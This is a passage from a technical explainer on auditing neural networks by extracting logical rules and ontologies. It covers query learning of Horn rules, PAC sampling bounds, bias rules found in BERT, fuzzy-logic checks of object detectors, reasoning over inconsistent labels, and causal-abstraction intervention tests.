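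In the third row, the learner has an impossible moving vehicle as well as the impossible red one it kept from the first row. It uses a membership query to check whether an object with only their shared features, vehicle and siren, is possible. It is not, so the rule needs neither colour nor movement on its left side. After the fourth row, another equivalence query finds no counterexample and the run ends. The run took five equivalence queries and one membership query, although the five features allow 32 different objects.

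### Sampling in place of equivalence queries

Answering a membership query only requires running the network on an input. Answering an equivalence query would require comparing a set of rules with the network's behaviour on all inputs, which *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) describes as almost always infeasible for practical systems. The usual substitute is to draw random inputs and compare the network's output with the rules' output on each. Any disagreement serves as a counterexample. If there is none, the learner stops.

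The number of inputs depends on how much error the auditor will accept. Suppose the rules disagree with the network on more than a share ε of inputs. The probability that m random inputs all miss the disagreement is less than e^(−εm). Since the learner may run many such tests, the risk of accepting bad rules has to stay small across all of them. One can allow the i-th test a risk of δ/2ⁱ, because these risks add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−εm) equal to δ/2ⁱ gives

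m = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first test needs 369 inputs, the tenth 993 and the fiftieth 3,766. With these test sizes, the learner has at most a 5% probability of stopping with rules that are wrong on more than 1% of inputs. Such a result is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

The 1% refers to the distribution from which the auditor draws inputs. If ambulances appear in 0.5% of the sampled street scenes, the rules could be wrong about every ambulance and still meet the guarantee. An auditor who cares about ambulances should therefore sample them separately. The guarantee also allows exceptions to a rule. *Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries* (2018) suggests adapting such algorithms to learn rules that explicitly allow a small fraction of counterexamples, but leaves this to future work.

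### Answers that fit no Horn theory

If a set of Horn rules accepts two objects, it also accepts the object that has only their shared features. A network's answers may lack this property. Suppose a network accepts an emergency vehicle that is an ambulance and one that is a fire engine, but rejects one that is neither. No set of Horn rules can reproduce these answers, because they follow the rule "every emergency vehicle is an ambulance or a fire engine", and a Horn rule cannot have "or" on its right side.

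The classic algorithm may then run forever. Given the rejected vehicle, it adds emergency → ambulance, emergency → fire engine and emergency → ⊥. The ambulance refutes the last two rules and the fire engine refutes the first. The hypothesis is empty again, so the same rejected vehicle can be the next counterexample. Blum and colleagues use a similar example to prove that the algorithm need not terminate.

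They therefore change the goal to learning the network's Horn envelope, the strongest set of Horn rules that its answers satisfy. Their algorithm stores the positive examples and sets aside a rejected object once these examples show that no Horn rule can exclude it. This version always terminates, although it can take exponential time if there are many such objects. In the emergency vehicle example, the envelope contains no rules, so an auditor who reads it would not learn that the network has a strict rule about emergency vehicles. A short list of Horn rules may mean that a network's behaviour has little structure, or that describing its structure requires "or".

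### Stereotypes as Horn rules

Blum and colleagues tried the approach on BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model trained on more text, using a base and a large version of each. The models filled in the missing pronoun in sentences such as "… was born after 1970 in Africa and is a dancer". Each example had 26 yes-or-no features, covering five periods, nine places, ten occupations and two genders. An example was positive if the model gave the pronoun that matched the gender a higher probability than the other pronoun. For one real male nurse, born in Germany in 1905, "She" had a probability of 79% and "He" 7%, so the example was negative.

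The researchers replaced equivalence queries with random samples and limited each run to 50, 100 or 200 of them. They ran each setting ten times per model. With 200, five rules appeared in every run for all four models:

- nurse ∧ male → ⊥
- priest ∧ female → ⊥
- mathematician ∧ female → ⊥
- footballer ∧ female → ⊥
- banker ∧ female → ⊥

The first rule means that the learner found no combination of period and place for which the model rated "He" more likely than "She" for a nurse. It does not show how large the difference was, since 51% against 49% would count the same as 79% against 7%. Other rules are harder to interpret, such as lawyer ∧ female → Australia, which all ten runs produced for BERT-large. This model may rate "She" more likely for lawyers only when they were born in Australia, or the samples may have missed the examples that would have refuted the rule.

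Trying every sentence would settle this. The template has six periods, ten places and eleven occupations, counting "unknown" as a value, so there are only 660 sentences. A single run with 200 simulated equivalence queries took 12 to 16 hours on average, depending on the model.

The limit on equivalence queries also means that these rules have no PAC guarantee, as Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) point out in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*. They extracted decision trees with such a guarantee from the same four models, setting ε at 0.2 and δ at 0.1. The most frequent rule in the trees was again that nurses are female. A tree with three decision nodes and at most ten training errors needed a sample of 277 sentences, and some trees needed more than 500. But the template allowed only 360 sentences, and testing all of them would have measured the trees'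 fidelity exactly. Sampling is more useful for networks with too many possible inputs to list, such as the camera system.

### Choosing a language that can be learned

Rules over a fixed list of features cannot express relations such as hasPart. To learn an ontology with such relations, the learner submits axioms instead of objects and uses membership queries to check whether a given subsumption follows from the target ontology. *Exact Learning of Lightweight Description Logic Ontologies* examines which description logics can be learned this way with a polynomial number of queries. The table applies its results to the axioms of the camera ontology.

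| Language | Camera axioms that fit | Learnable with both kinds of query? |
|---|---|---|
| DL-Lite (two versions) | 1, 2 and 3 | Yes, with polynomially many queries; whether polynomial time is enough is an open question |
| EL with only a concept name on the right | 1, 2 and 4 | Yes, in polynomial time |
| EL | 1 to 4 | No, even without recursive definitions |

EL is hard to learn because it allows "has a … that is a …" on both sides of an axiom. Axiom 3 has this construction on the right (every emergency vehicle has a siren), and axiom 4 has it on the left (a vehicle with a siren has priority). A learner can handle either form alone, but the two can interact in too many ways. The positive results in the table require both kinds of query, so they don't apply to an auditor who can only make membership queries.

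This complicates the choice of language, since EL is attractive for its fast reasoning. An auditor can use the restricted form of EL to find out what leads a network to treat something as a priority vehicle, or DL-Lite to find out which parts an ambulance has according to the network. Separate runs for the two forms would miss axioms that need the construction on both sides. Another option is to forbid nested expressions and fix the vocabulary in advance. If the permitted axioms are short enough, their number stays polynomial, and a program can query the network about each one.

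These are worst-case results, so a particular EL ontology may still be easy to learn. They also assume that the teacher answers truthfully according to one fixed ontology, which is a strong assumption about a language model.

### Questioning larger models

Ozaki's group later moved on to larger language models. *Actively Learning Ontologies from LLMs* (Magnini, Ozaki and Squarcialupi, 2024) first tested GPT and other models on individual axioms. *Actively Learning EL Terminologies from Large Language Models* (Magnini, Squarcialupi and colleagues, 2025) then ran a complete learning algorithm with four open models of 7 to 47 billion parameters: Mistral, Mixtral, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The program translates each possible axiom into a question such as "Can algae be considered a subcategory of plant?" It simulates equivalence queries with random axioms, using 542 for a small ontology about animals.

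The researchers gave the program the vocabulary of an existing ontology and measured how much of the ontology it could reconstruct. As a control, they replaced the language model with a perfect teacher, a program that answers from the ontology itself. The table shows F1 scores. For the medical ontologies, they tested only one model, Mistral, with one prompt.

| Ontology | Language model as teacher | Perfect teacher |
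|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.78 (best of 16 set-ups) | 0.97 |
| Cells | 0.48 (best of 15 set-ups) | 1.00 |
| Nine medical ontologies | 0.25–0.43 | 0.96–1.00 |

The learning algorithm works well on these ontologies despite discouraging theoretical results, so most of the errors come from the models' answers, which newer models would probably improve. But a low F1 score need not mean that the extraction failed. If a model consistently classifies all carnivores as mammals, as Mistral did, an auditor would want the extracted ontology to contain that mistake. F1 against a reference ontology measures whether the model is right. Measuring fidelity would require comparing the extracted ontology with further answers from the model.

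Some of the answers also depended heavily on the prompt. For the animal ontology, Mixtral scored 0.78 with a simple instruction to answer "True" or "False". A longer prompt that advised it to answer "False" when unsure reduced the score to 0.37. For the cell ontology, the longer prompt led to an empty ontology. Llama 2 had the opposite problem when the questions were in a formal ontology syntax, producing a cell ontology that implied every axiom in the test.

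Magnini and colleagues also had to deal with contradictory answers. A model may answer that every A is a B and every B is a C, but that not every A is a C. The program then treats the rejected axiom as true, because it follows from the other two. If a model might change its answer to a repeated question, the program keeps the first answer. These choices make it possible to build an ontology, but they remove inconsistencies that an auditor would want to see. An audit should record every answer that the program overrode and repeat a sample of the questions.

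### Trees guided by an ontology

An ontology can also guide the extraction of rules. Trepan, an algorithm from the 1990s, builds a decision tree that imitates a network. At each node, it generates new examples, runs the network on them and picks the feature that best separates the network's answers, as measured by information gain. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, present a version called Trepan Reloaded, which favours features that correspond to general concepts. It multiplies the information gain of a feature X by

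log(number of subconcepts of X) / log(number of subconcepts in the whole ontology)

In the paper's example, an ontology about loans has 13 subconcepts. "Entity" has 12, so its gain is multiplied by 0.97, while "loan applicant" has 2, so its gain is multiplied by 0.27. A feature that is missing from the ontology has a gain of zero, so the tree cannot use it.

Confalonieri and colleagues extracted trees from two small networks, one for loan decisions and one for heart disease. They then asked 63 people to use the trees in three tasks: classifying a case, judging whether a statement about the tree was true, and working out what a person could change to get a different decision.

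| Task | Correct, Trepan | Correct, Trepan Reloaded | Average time, Trepan | Average time, Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 87% | 94% | 43 s | 24 s |
| Judge a statement | 78% | 90% | 28 s | 21 s |
| Change the decision | 49% | 67% | 117 s | 58 s |

People also rated the new trees as easier to understand. The participants were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers, and 47 of them already knew something about decision trees, so other people might find both kinds harder. Still, the improvement is considerable, and fidelity fell only slightly, from 92.8% to 92.6% for loans and from 89.3% to 88.2% for heart disease.

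The small change in fidelity should worry an auditor, though. One of the ordinary loan trees uses credit history and education. The corresponding tree from Trepan Reloaded can't use either, because the ontology doesn't contain them. It begins with gender instead, partly because gender is a more general concept in the ontology. If trees with such different features can imitate a network almost equally well, an auditor can't tell from high fidelity which features the network relies on. The study measured whether people understood the tree, but someone who reads it correctly may still get the wrong advice about obtaining a loan if the network's decision depends on credit history.

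### Rules over internal concepts

All the methods so far in this section use only a network's inputs and outputs, so they can describe its behaviour but not how it produces that behaviour. Suppose two networks give the same output for every possible input, but one represents sirens internally and the other has memorised patterns of pixels. Every membership query has the same answer for both, so a learner that asks both the same questions will extract the same rules.

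Rules can describe the inside of a network only if they refer to its activations. In *Looking inside the black-box* (2022), Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro, Gonçalves and Leite used mapping networks to read concepts from a network's activations, and then induced a logical theory that relates those concepts to the network's output. Unlike in the earlier work on trains, the axioms come from the network's own activations and outputs, although people still define the concepts.

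In the train example, one would record for each picture the type the main network outputs and whether the mapping networks detect a long train, a freight train and so on. A rule learner then looks for a small set of rules, such as LongTrain ∧ FreightTrain → TypeB, that reproduces the main network's outputs.

Such a rule can help locate an error. Suppose the network classifies a long passenger train as type B. This would be an exception to a rule learned from the pictures' true features. But if the mapping networks show that the activations represent the train as a freight train, the rule over internal concepts still holds, and the mistake probably lies in how the network recognises wagons rather than in how it combines concepts. This diagnosis depends on accurate mapping networks, because an error in one of them would look the same.

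A rule can hold without exception even if the output does not depend on these concepts. The auditor can test for this dependence only by changing the activations.

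## What a proof about the ontology says about the network

Once an auditor has an ontology, a reasoner can prove what its axioms entail. In the camera ontology, the first four axioms entail that every ambulance is a priority vehicle. This proof doesn't establish that the network treats every ambulance as a priority vehicle, even though the ontology was extracted from the network.

This does not follow, because the reasoner's proof uses only the axioms. The argument also needs the premise that the network's concept labels satisfy the axioms on every input in scope. The labels are all the yes-or-no answers that probes read from the network for a picture, including the answer for "priority vehicle". With this premise the argument is valid, because anything that satisfies the axioms also satisfies whatever they entail.

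Extraction does not supply the premise. Clustering, concept lattices and rule learning all produce candidate axioms from a limited number of cases, and Xiong's inclusion scores are matters of degree. Renkhoff and colleagues found that current methods are partly sufficient for testing the logical and neural parts of a combined system separately, but the missing premise is about the connection between those parts.

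A reasoner can hide a violation. Suppose the ontology contains the axiom that every ambulance is a priority vehicle, but the network labels a picture "ambulance" and not "priority vehicle". If the auditor passes only the first label to the reasoner, the reasoner derives the second, and the result looks correct although the network didn't assign that label. The auditor has to compare derived labels with the network's own. Even if they always match, the labels may be wrong. If the network labels a real ambulance as a van, the axiom about ambulances isn't applied to it.

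### Approximate axioms do not chain

Suppose the auditor has labels for 10,000 road vehicles. Of these, 100 are ambulances, and 9,800 of the 10,000 have the label "must stop at red lights". Ambulance ⊑ RoadVehicle then holds in 100% of cases and RoadVehicle ⊑ MustStop in 98%. A reasoner that treats both axioms as exact concludes that every ambulance must stop. But the 200 exceptions to the second axiom may include all 100 ambulances, in which case the conclusion is false for every ambulance.

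Logicians know this problem from the example of Tweety the penguin. Penguins are birds, and birds can generally fly, but penguins generally cannot. *The New Tweety Puzzle* (Unterhuber and Schurz, 2013) notes that we should conclude that Tweety cannot fly, because "penguin" is more specific than "bird". Standard description logics do not give priority to the more specific class.

Gilio, Pfeifer and Sanfilippo (2016), in *Transitivity in coherence-based probability logic*, worked out what one needs to know to get a guarantee. Let y be the share of As that are Bs, x the share of Bs that are Cs, and t the share of As among everything that is an A or a B. If t is above zero, the share of As that are Cs is at least

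max(0, xy − (1 − t)(1 − x)/t)

For the ambulances, y = 1, x = 0.98 and t = 0.01. The second expression is 0.98 − 1.98 = −1, so the guaranteed share is zero. If 1,000 of the 10,000 vehicles were ambulances, the guaranteed share would be 80%, because the 200 exceptions could cover only a fifth of the ambulances. The guarantee disappears when ambulances make up 2% or less of the vehicles, so it is weakest for rare concepts.

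### A bound that does hold

Errors are easier to control if the auditor measures violations as a share of all inputs, rather than of the inputs to which an axiom applies. In a chain of ten axioms, A₀ ⊑ A₁, A₁ ⊑ A₂ and so on up to A₉ ⊑ A₁₀, an input violates an axiom if it has the label on the left but not the one on the right.

A picture violates the conclusion A₀ ⊑ A₁₀ if it has A₀ but lacks A₁₀. Some label in the chain is then the first one missing, and the picture violates the link leading to that label. The conclusion's violation rate is therefore at most the sum of the ten links' rates. If each link fails on 1% of pictures, the conclusion fails on at most 10%.

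The 10% limit guarantees nothing about a concept present in only 5% of pictures, since the conclusion could be false for all of them. If the concept is present in half of all pictures, the conclusion can be false for at most a fifth of those pictures.

The same reasoning covers axioms that do not form a chain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. This is the tightest bound possible in general if the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them. If three of an extracted ontology's 1,000 doubtful axioms are enough to derive a conclusion, only the error rates of those three count toward the bound.

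A conclusion can also be safer because it has several sources of support. In *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say they are Democrats. "Exactly 629 are Democrats" follows from the answers, but it depends on every one of them. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, the uncertainties add up to 10, and a bound above 1 guarantees nothing. "At least 600 are Democrats" is false only if at least 30 of the 629 answers are wrong. A refined bound therefore divides each answer's uncertainty by 30, for a total of 629 × 0.01/30, or about 21%. Similarly, an auditor can put more trust in the label "emergency vehicle" if the siren, the markings and the flashing lights each support it separately.

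### Wrong labels and contradictions

The labels contain errors too. Suppose the auditor reads 50 labels for each object, and each label has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The probability that all 50 are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of objects have at least one wrong label. Without independence, the share could be anywhere from 1%, if every object with a wrong label has all 50 wrong, to 50%, if no object has more than one wrong label. Adams and Levine point out that independence is an extra assumption about the world that cannot be derived from logic alone.

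Many wrong labels cause no contradiction, but a single contradiction makes classical logic useless, because any statement can then be derived. Object o17, for example, is labelled both Ambulance and Pedestrian, and the axioms imply that it is not a pedestrian. From "o17 is a pedestrian" it follows that "o17 is a pedestrian or the road is clear". Since o17 is not a pedestrian, the road must be clear. The same steps would also prove that the road is not clear. If the auditor stores the labels for a million pictures together, a contradiction in one picture affects the answers about all the others. Reasoning about each picture separately keeps the problem within that picture.

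### Degrees of truth

Fuzzy logic replaces "true" and "false" with numbers from 0 to 1, so a slight conflict between labels lowers a score instead of causing a contradiction. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid used it in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (2022) to check two object detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1. Their main rule was that body parts belong to a person. For each of five body parts (eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles), they trained a small linear probe on one of the detector's inner layers to estimate whether the part is present at each position in the image.

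If a pixel has an arm score of 0.8 but a person score of 0.3, ordinary logic with a threshold of 0.5 makes the rule false. Fuzzy logics give intermediate values. Łukasiewicz logic, for example, defines the truth of "if a, then b" as min(1, 1 − a + b), which is 0.5 here. A low value suggests that the detector has missed a person whose arm its inner layers represent.

Schwalbe and colleagues used this to flag images in which the detector had missed a large enough part of a person. The table compares ordinary logic with Łukasiewicz logic, in both cases after adjusting the probes' scores to be closer to real probabilities.

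| Detector | Logic | AUROC | F1 at threshold 0.5 | F1 at best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | Ordinary | 0.620 | 0.144 | 0.458 |
| Mask R-CNN | Fuzzy | 0.632 | 0.295 | 0.461 |
| EfficientDet D1 | Ordinary | 0.676 | 0.411 | 0.749 |
| EfficientDet D1 | Fuzzy | 0.695 | 0.592 | 0.755 |

Fuzzy logic helps considerably with an untuned alarm threshold, but hardly at all with a tuned one. The alarm is also weak. Schwalbe and colleagues counted 27.7% of the test images as faulty, so an alarm on every image would have an F1 score of 0.43. Mask R-CNN's best score is only 0.46. For EfficientDet, one threshold catches at least 98% of faulty images, with at least 60% of alarms correct. But the AUROC is about 0.7, so this threshold probably also sets off the alarm for most sound images.

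A stricter threshold is more useful to an auditor. It caught only about 10% of EfficientDet's faulty images, but at least 95% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers looked at the images with the lowest scores, they found a specific weakness that an auditor could follow up: EfficientDet sometimes misses people whose faces are only slightly hidden.

Probe errors probably cause some of the alarms. Even at the probes' best thresholds, the areas they marked overlapped with the true areas in only 14–44% of the two areas combined. Schwalbe and colleagues acknowledge that a broken rule need not mean a detection error, and that their method has the usual limits of testing on data. Averaged over all pixels and images, the rule had a truth value of about 0.99 for Mask R-CNN and 0.98 for EfficientDet. These averages offer little reassurance because the rule is trivially true wherever there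 is no body part, which includes most of a typical image.

Fuzzy logic doesn't solve the chaining problem either. If ten links each have a truth value of 0.99, combining them with "and" gives 0.90 in Łukasiewicz logic, 0.904 in product logic, which multiplies the values, and 0.99 in Gödel logic, which takes the smallest. How much certainty a long derivation loses therefore depends on which logic the auditor chooses. None of these numbers is an error rate, because knowing how often each link is true isn't enough to calculate how often they are all true together.

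### Axioms with percentages

The axioms can also include the exceptions. Statistical EL, an extension of EL, allows axioms such as "between 98% and 100% of road vehicles must stop at red lights". This describes the labels accurately, but reasoning takes much more computation. *Statistical EL is ExpTime-complete* (2019) proves that checking such an ontology for contradictions takes exponential time in the worst case, even if the only numbers in it are 0, 0.5 and 1, whereas ordinary EL needs only polynomial time.

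The answers may also be uninformative. Unless the ontology also specified how common ambulances are, a correct reasoner could only conclude that between 0% and 100% of ambulances must stop. That is still better than the false certainty of the original axiom.

### Reasoning despite contradictions

An auditor can also keep the exact axioms and change how the reasoner handles contradictory labels. *ABox Abduction for Inconsistent Knowledge Bases under Repair Semantics* (2026) defines a repair as a set of facts that is consistent with the axioms but would contradict them if any removed fact were added back.

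Suppose an object has the labels Ambulance, FireEngine and Red, and the ontology says that ambulances and fire engines are both emergency vehicles but that nothing is both an ambulance and a fire engine. There are two repairs, one with Ambulance and Red and the other with FireEngine and Red. *Querying and Repairing Inconsistent Prioritized Knowledge Bases* (2020) describes three ways to draw conclusions from them:

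| Conclusion | From the facts that all repairs share (IAR) | From every repair (AR) | From at least one repair (brave) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is red | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is an emergency vehicle | No | Yes | Yes |
| It is an ambulance | No | No | Yes |

AR seems the most sensible choice here, since the object is an emergency vehicle whichever label is wrong. However, AR reasoning is coNP-complete for both EL with ⊥ and the common versions of DL-Lite, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. *Dealing with Inconsistency for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2025) reports that IAR is tractable for a version of DL-Lite but not for more expressive logics. It also suggests choosing between repairs based on which facts are more reliable, and a probe's scores could provide this information.

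Paraconsistent logics instead allow a statement to be both true and false without everything else following from it. They can be too permissive. *Queries With Exact Truth Values in Paraconsistent Description Logics* (2024) finds that the ordinary version of one such logic accepts even more answers than brave reasoning. Asking only for statements that are true and not also false may miss answers that even IAR accepts.

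These repairs always remove facts and keep the axioms, which is risky if the axioms came from a network. Suppose an ambulance has the correct label "need not stop at red lights". This contradicts the extracted axiom that all road vehicles must stop at red lights, so every repair drops one of the ambulance's labels, even though the axiom is wrong. An auditor who uses repairs should record the contradictions, because they may be the most informative part of the result.

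### Making a narrower claim

The auditor can instead limit the claim to cases where the axioms are more likely to hold. The axiom "Every road vehicle other than an emergency vehicle must stop" excludes the known exception, but it uses negation, which makes reasoning take exponential time in the worst case. Writing separate axioms for cars, buses and lorries avoids negation but makes the list longer.

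Another way to narrow the claim is to abstain in doubtful cases. *What You See Is What You Certify* (2026) uses an ontology that lists which features each class may have. A program reads an object's visible features and certifies a class only if those features rule out every other class. If at least two features rule out each alternative, one misreading cannot make an alternative fit. But if the program infers one feature from another, such as markings from a siren, a single mistake can corrupt both. The paper describes its certificates as logical statements with no statistical guarantee, so one still has to measure how often they are wrong.

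A claim can also become too narrow to be useful. The scope "every picture that the network labels as an ambulance" is easy to define, but it leaves out the pictures of ambulances that the network misses, which may matter most.

### What testing can support

Testing cannot prove that the labels always satisfy the axioms, but it can put an upper bound on how often they fail. Suppose the auditor draws 3,000 independent pictures and finds no violation. If the true violation rate were 0.1%, the probability of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%, and as with sampled equivalence queries, a higher rate would make it even less likely. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1%. After n pictures without a violation, the upper bound at the same confidence is about 3/n.

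Testing the ontology as a whole is best. If a picture satisfies all the axioms, it satisfies everything they entail. So if none of the 3,000 pictures violates any axiom, the 0.1% limit applies to every conclusion at once, however long its derivation. The errors in a chain of ten links add up only if the auditor has just a separate limit for each link.

The test pictures must have played no part in choosing the axioms. Suppose an extraction method proposes 1,000 axioms, and each is violated by 0.1% of pictures. About 50 of them would hold on all 3,000 test pictures by luck, and testing an ontology made from those 50 on the same pictures would find no violations. Consecutive video frames are not independent, so 3,000 of them provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate scenes.

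Like a PAC guarantee, the limit applies only to the distribution from which the pictures came. If 15 of the 3,000 pictures show ambulances, finding no violation among those 15 shows only that the violation rate for ambulances is probably below 18%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the auditor needs 3,000 pictures of ambulances. Pictures taken in daylight would provide little evidence about ambulances at night.

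Even 0.1% may be too high, because for a camera that processes 30 frames a second, it could mean a violation every 33 seconds on average. Testing more pictures lowers the limit but never brings it to zero. Ruling out violations on every input in a defined set requires reasoning from the network's weights.

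## Testing whether the network uses the extracted concepts

A layer can contain information that no later layer uses. So even if the labels that probes read from a network satisfied every axiom on every input, the network's output might not depend on any of them.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network receives three numbers, x, y and z, and outputs their sum. It has three hidden units:

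- Unit 1 computes x + y.
- Unit 2 computes x + y + z.
- Unit 3 copies z.

The output is the value of unit 2. For the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. No later part of the network uses unit 1, so the output stays 6 even if someone sets that unit to 1,000. A probe can still recover x + y perfectly from unit 1, which might wrongly suggest that the network first adds x and y and then adds z. The camera network could also have a siren direction that it doesn't use, since training does little to remove harmless information.

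### An intervention step by step

To find out whether the network uses its siren direction, the auditor changes the activation along that direction and records what happens to the output. In the toy layer with two units, where the siren direction is (0.6, 0.8), a test on one pair of pictures has six steps:

1. Write down a prediction. If the network uses the concept, giving a taxi the siren score of an ambulance should change the output to "priority vehicle".
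2. Run the network on the taxi, called the base, and record the activation, say (−1, 0.5). Its siren score is −0.2.
3. Run the network on the ambulance, called the source. Its activation is (2, 1), with a siren score of 2.0.
4. Add 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) to the taxi's activation, which gives (0.32, 2.26). The siren score is now 2.0, and the part of the activation perpendicular to the siren direction has not changed.
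5. Pass the new activation through the remaining layers and record the output.
6. Repeat the test with equally large changes in random directions, because any large disturbance might change the output.

Taking the new score from a real picture keeps it within the range that the network normally produces.

The same test can check an axiom, but the auditor first has to turn the axiom into a computation, because an axiom only describes which labels go together. For axiom 4 (a vehicle with a siren has priority), the network might detect vehicles and sirens separately and report a priority vehicle if it finds both. The table shows what should happen if the auditor replaces only the siren score.

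| Base | Source | Output before | Predicted output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Ambulance | No priority | Priority |
| Taxi | Factory with a siren | No priority | Priority |
| Ambulance | Taxi | Priority | No priority |
| Tree | Ambulance | No priority | No priority |

The second row checks that the direction represents sirens and not ambulances in general. The third row also requires an assumption missing from the axiom, that only a siren gives a vehicle priority. An idle direction would pass the fourth row, because no change is predicted there. If 90% of an auditor's pairs were like this, an idle direction would score 90%, so the auditor has to count the pairs with a predicted change separately.

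### Causal abstraction

An interchange intervention replaces part of a base activation with the corresponding part of a source activation. One can do the same to an algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines the result as the output for the base input with the chosen variables set to the values they would have for the source input.

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of its intermediate variables can be matched to a separate part of the network, so that interventions on the variables and on the matching parts always lead to the same output. Take the algorithm that first computes S = x + y and then adds z. On the base input (1, 2, 3), it outputs 6. Replacing S with its value from the source input (4, 5, 6) changes the output to 9 + 3 = 12. If some part of a network matches S, replacing that part's value in the same way should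 also change the network's output from 6 to 12, and the same must hold for every other pair of inputs.

The network with the idle unit fails this test. Replacing unit 1 or unit 3 leaves the output at 6, and replacing unit 2 changes it to 15. The network adds correctly, but no single unit plays the role of S.

Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge how two sentences are logically related, for example whether one contradicts the other. BERT reached 88.5% accuracy on a hard test, compared with 46.3% for an LSTM, an older type of network. They then looked for parts of BERT that act as intermediate steps in a logical algorithm, such as working out how the objects of the two sentences are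 related. For each step, they used a stricter measure than interchange intervention accuracy. They tried all one million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples and looked for the largest set of examples within which every interchange worked.

For almost every step of the algorithm, the researchers found a sizable set of examples on which BERT agreed with it, but the sets for the LSTM were much smaller. Probes found the relation between the objects in nearly every location examined, but interventions showed that only a few of these locations affect the output in the predicted way. This is good evidence that probes overstate what a network uses. The agreement with the algorithm is probably somewhat overstated too, because the researchers selected the best location and the best set of examples after seeing the results. An auditor should choose the location first and then test it on new pairs of examples.

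### How flexible the mapping may be

So far, each variable has corresponded to a unit or a direction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory to variables spread over overlapping sets of units. The experimenter applies a reversible function, called the alignment map, to the layer's activation, replaces some of the resulting numbers, and then applies the function's inverse. In the siren test, for example, the map is a rotation that turns the siren direction into an axis.

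The result depends on which maps the auditor allows. In the addition network, suppose the map keeps units 1 and 3 but replaces unit 2 with the difference between units 2 and 3, which equals x + y. This difference is 3 for the base (1, 2, 3) and 9 for the source (4, 5, 6). Replacing 3 with 9 and reversing the map sets unit 2 to 9 + 3 = 12, so the output is 12, as predicted. Replacing z also gives the predicted output. With this map, the network passes every test for an algorithm that computes x + y first, although it doesn't compute x + y first. The map subtracts z and adds it back, using a copy of z that the network itself doesn't use. If the auditor allows only rotations, no map makes the network pass every test.

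Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much more general result. If the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, for interventions whose values come from real inputs. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
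- No two inputs produce the same activation in any layer.
- For every layer and every possible output, some activation in that layer leads to that output.
- The network has enough layers and units to match the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the map can work as a lookup table. Each activation identifies its input, so the map can store the algorithm's answer for every combination of base and source, along with an activation that makes the remaining layers produce that answer. The map, rather than the network, then contains the algorithm's reasoning. The second and third assumptions can fail in practice, but Sutter and colleagues argue that language models come close to satisfying them.

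They also tested whether training can find such maps. One task was to decide whether two comparisons, x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄, have the same result. For a small trained network, rotations gave much lower interchange accuracy in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network makes the comparisons. With a non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached over 80% even on networks with random weights.

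The second task used sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to …", where the answer is Juana. Of four Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned this task. But with non-linear maps, interchange accuracy was 100% even for randomly initialised models of every size. One algorithm for the first task never got above about 50% with any map, which the researchers attribute to the map being too small. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but training may not find it.

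Restricting the map makes the test informative again. For the largest Pythia model, accuracy with a linear map rose along with the model's own ability and approached 100% only after full training. But the conclusion then depends on the linear representation hypothesis, and a concept that the network uses but represents nonlinearly could fail the test. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, so the map may have learned some of the task. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

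Testing the map on kinds of input it wasn't trained on also helps. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map's accuracy was low. An auditor could train the map on ambulances and police cars and test it on fire engines.

### Explanations of random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so an extraction method that finds a convincing ontology in one is describing something other than learning. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that appeared to respond, because it tested a large number of places without allowing for chance. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that many methods for explaining neural networks have a similar problem, and propose a test. One applies the whole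 method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The researchers used 100 copies in three experiments with linear probes:

| Concept | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer beats guessing, but none is statistically distinguishable from random networks |
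| Part of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers beat random networks |
| Latitude and longitude of a place | Pythia, 160 million parameters | The final layers beat random networks, but the input vectors for the place names already explain about 45% of the variation |

The last experiment kept the trained input vectors and randomised only the later layers. Words like "awful" are in the input, and random layers preserve enough of them for a probe to use, so these results don't mean that BERT lacks information about film reviews. Comparing a probe with guessing shows that a concept is readable, but measuring how much training contributed requires a comparison with random networks.

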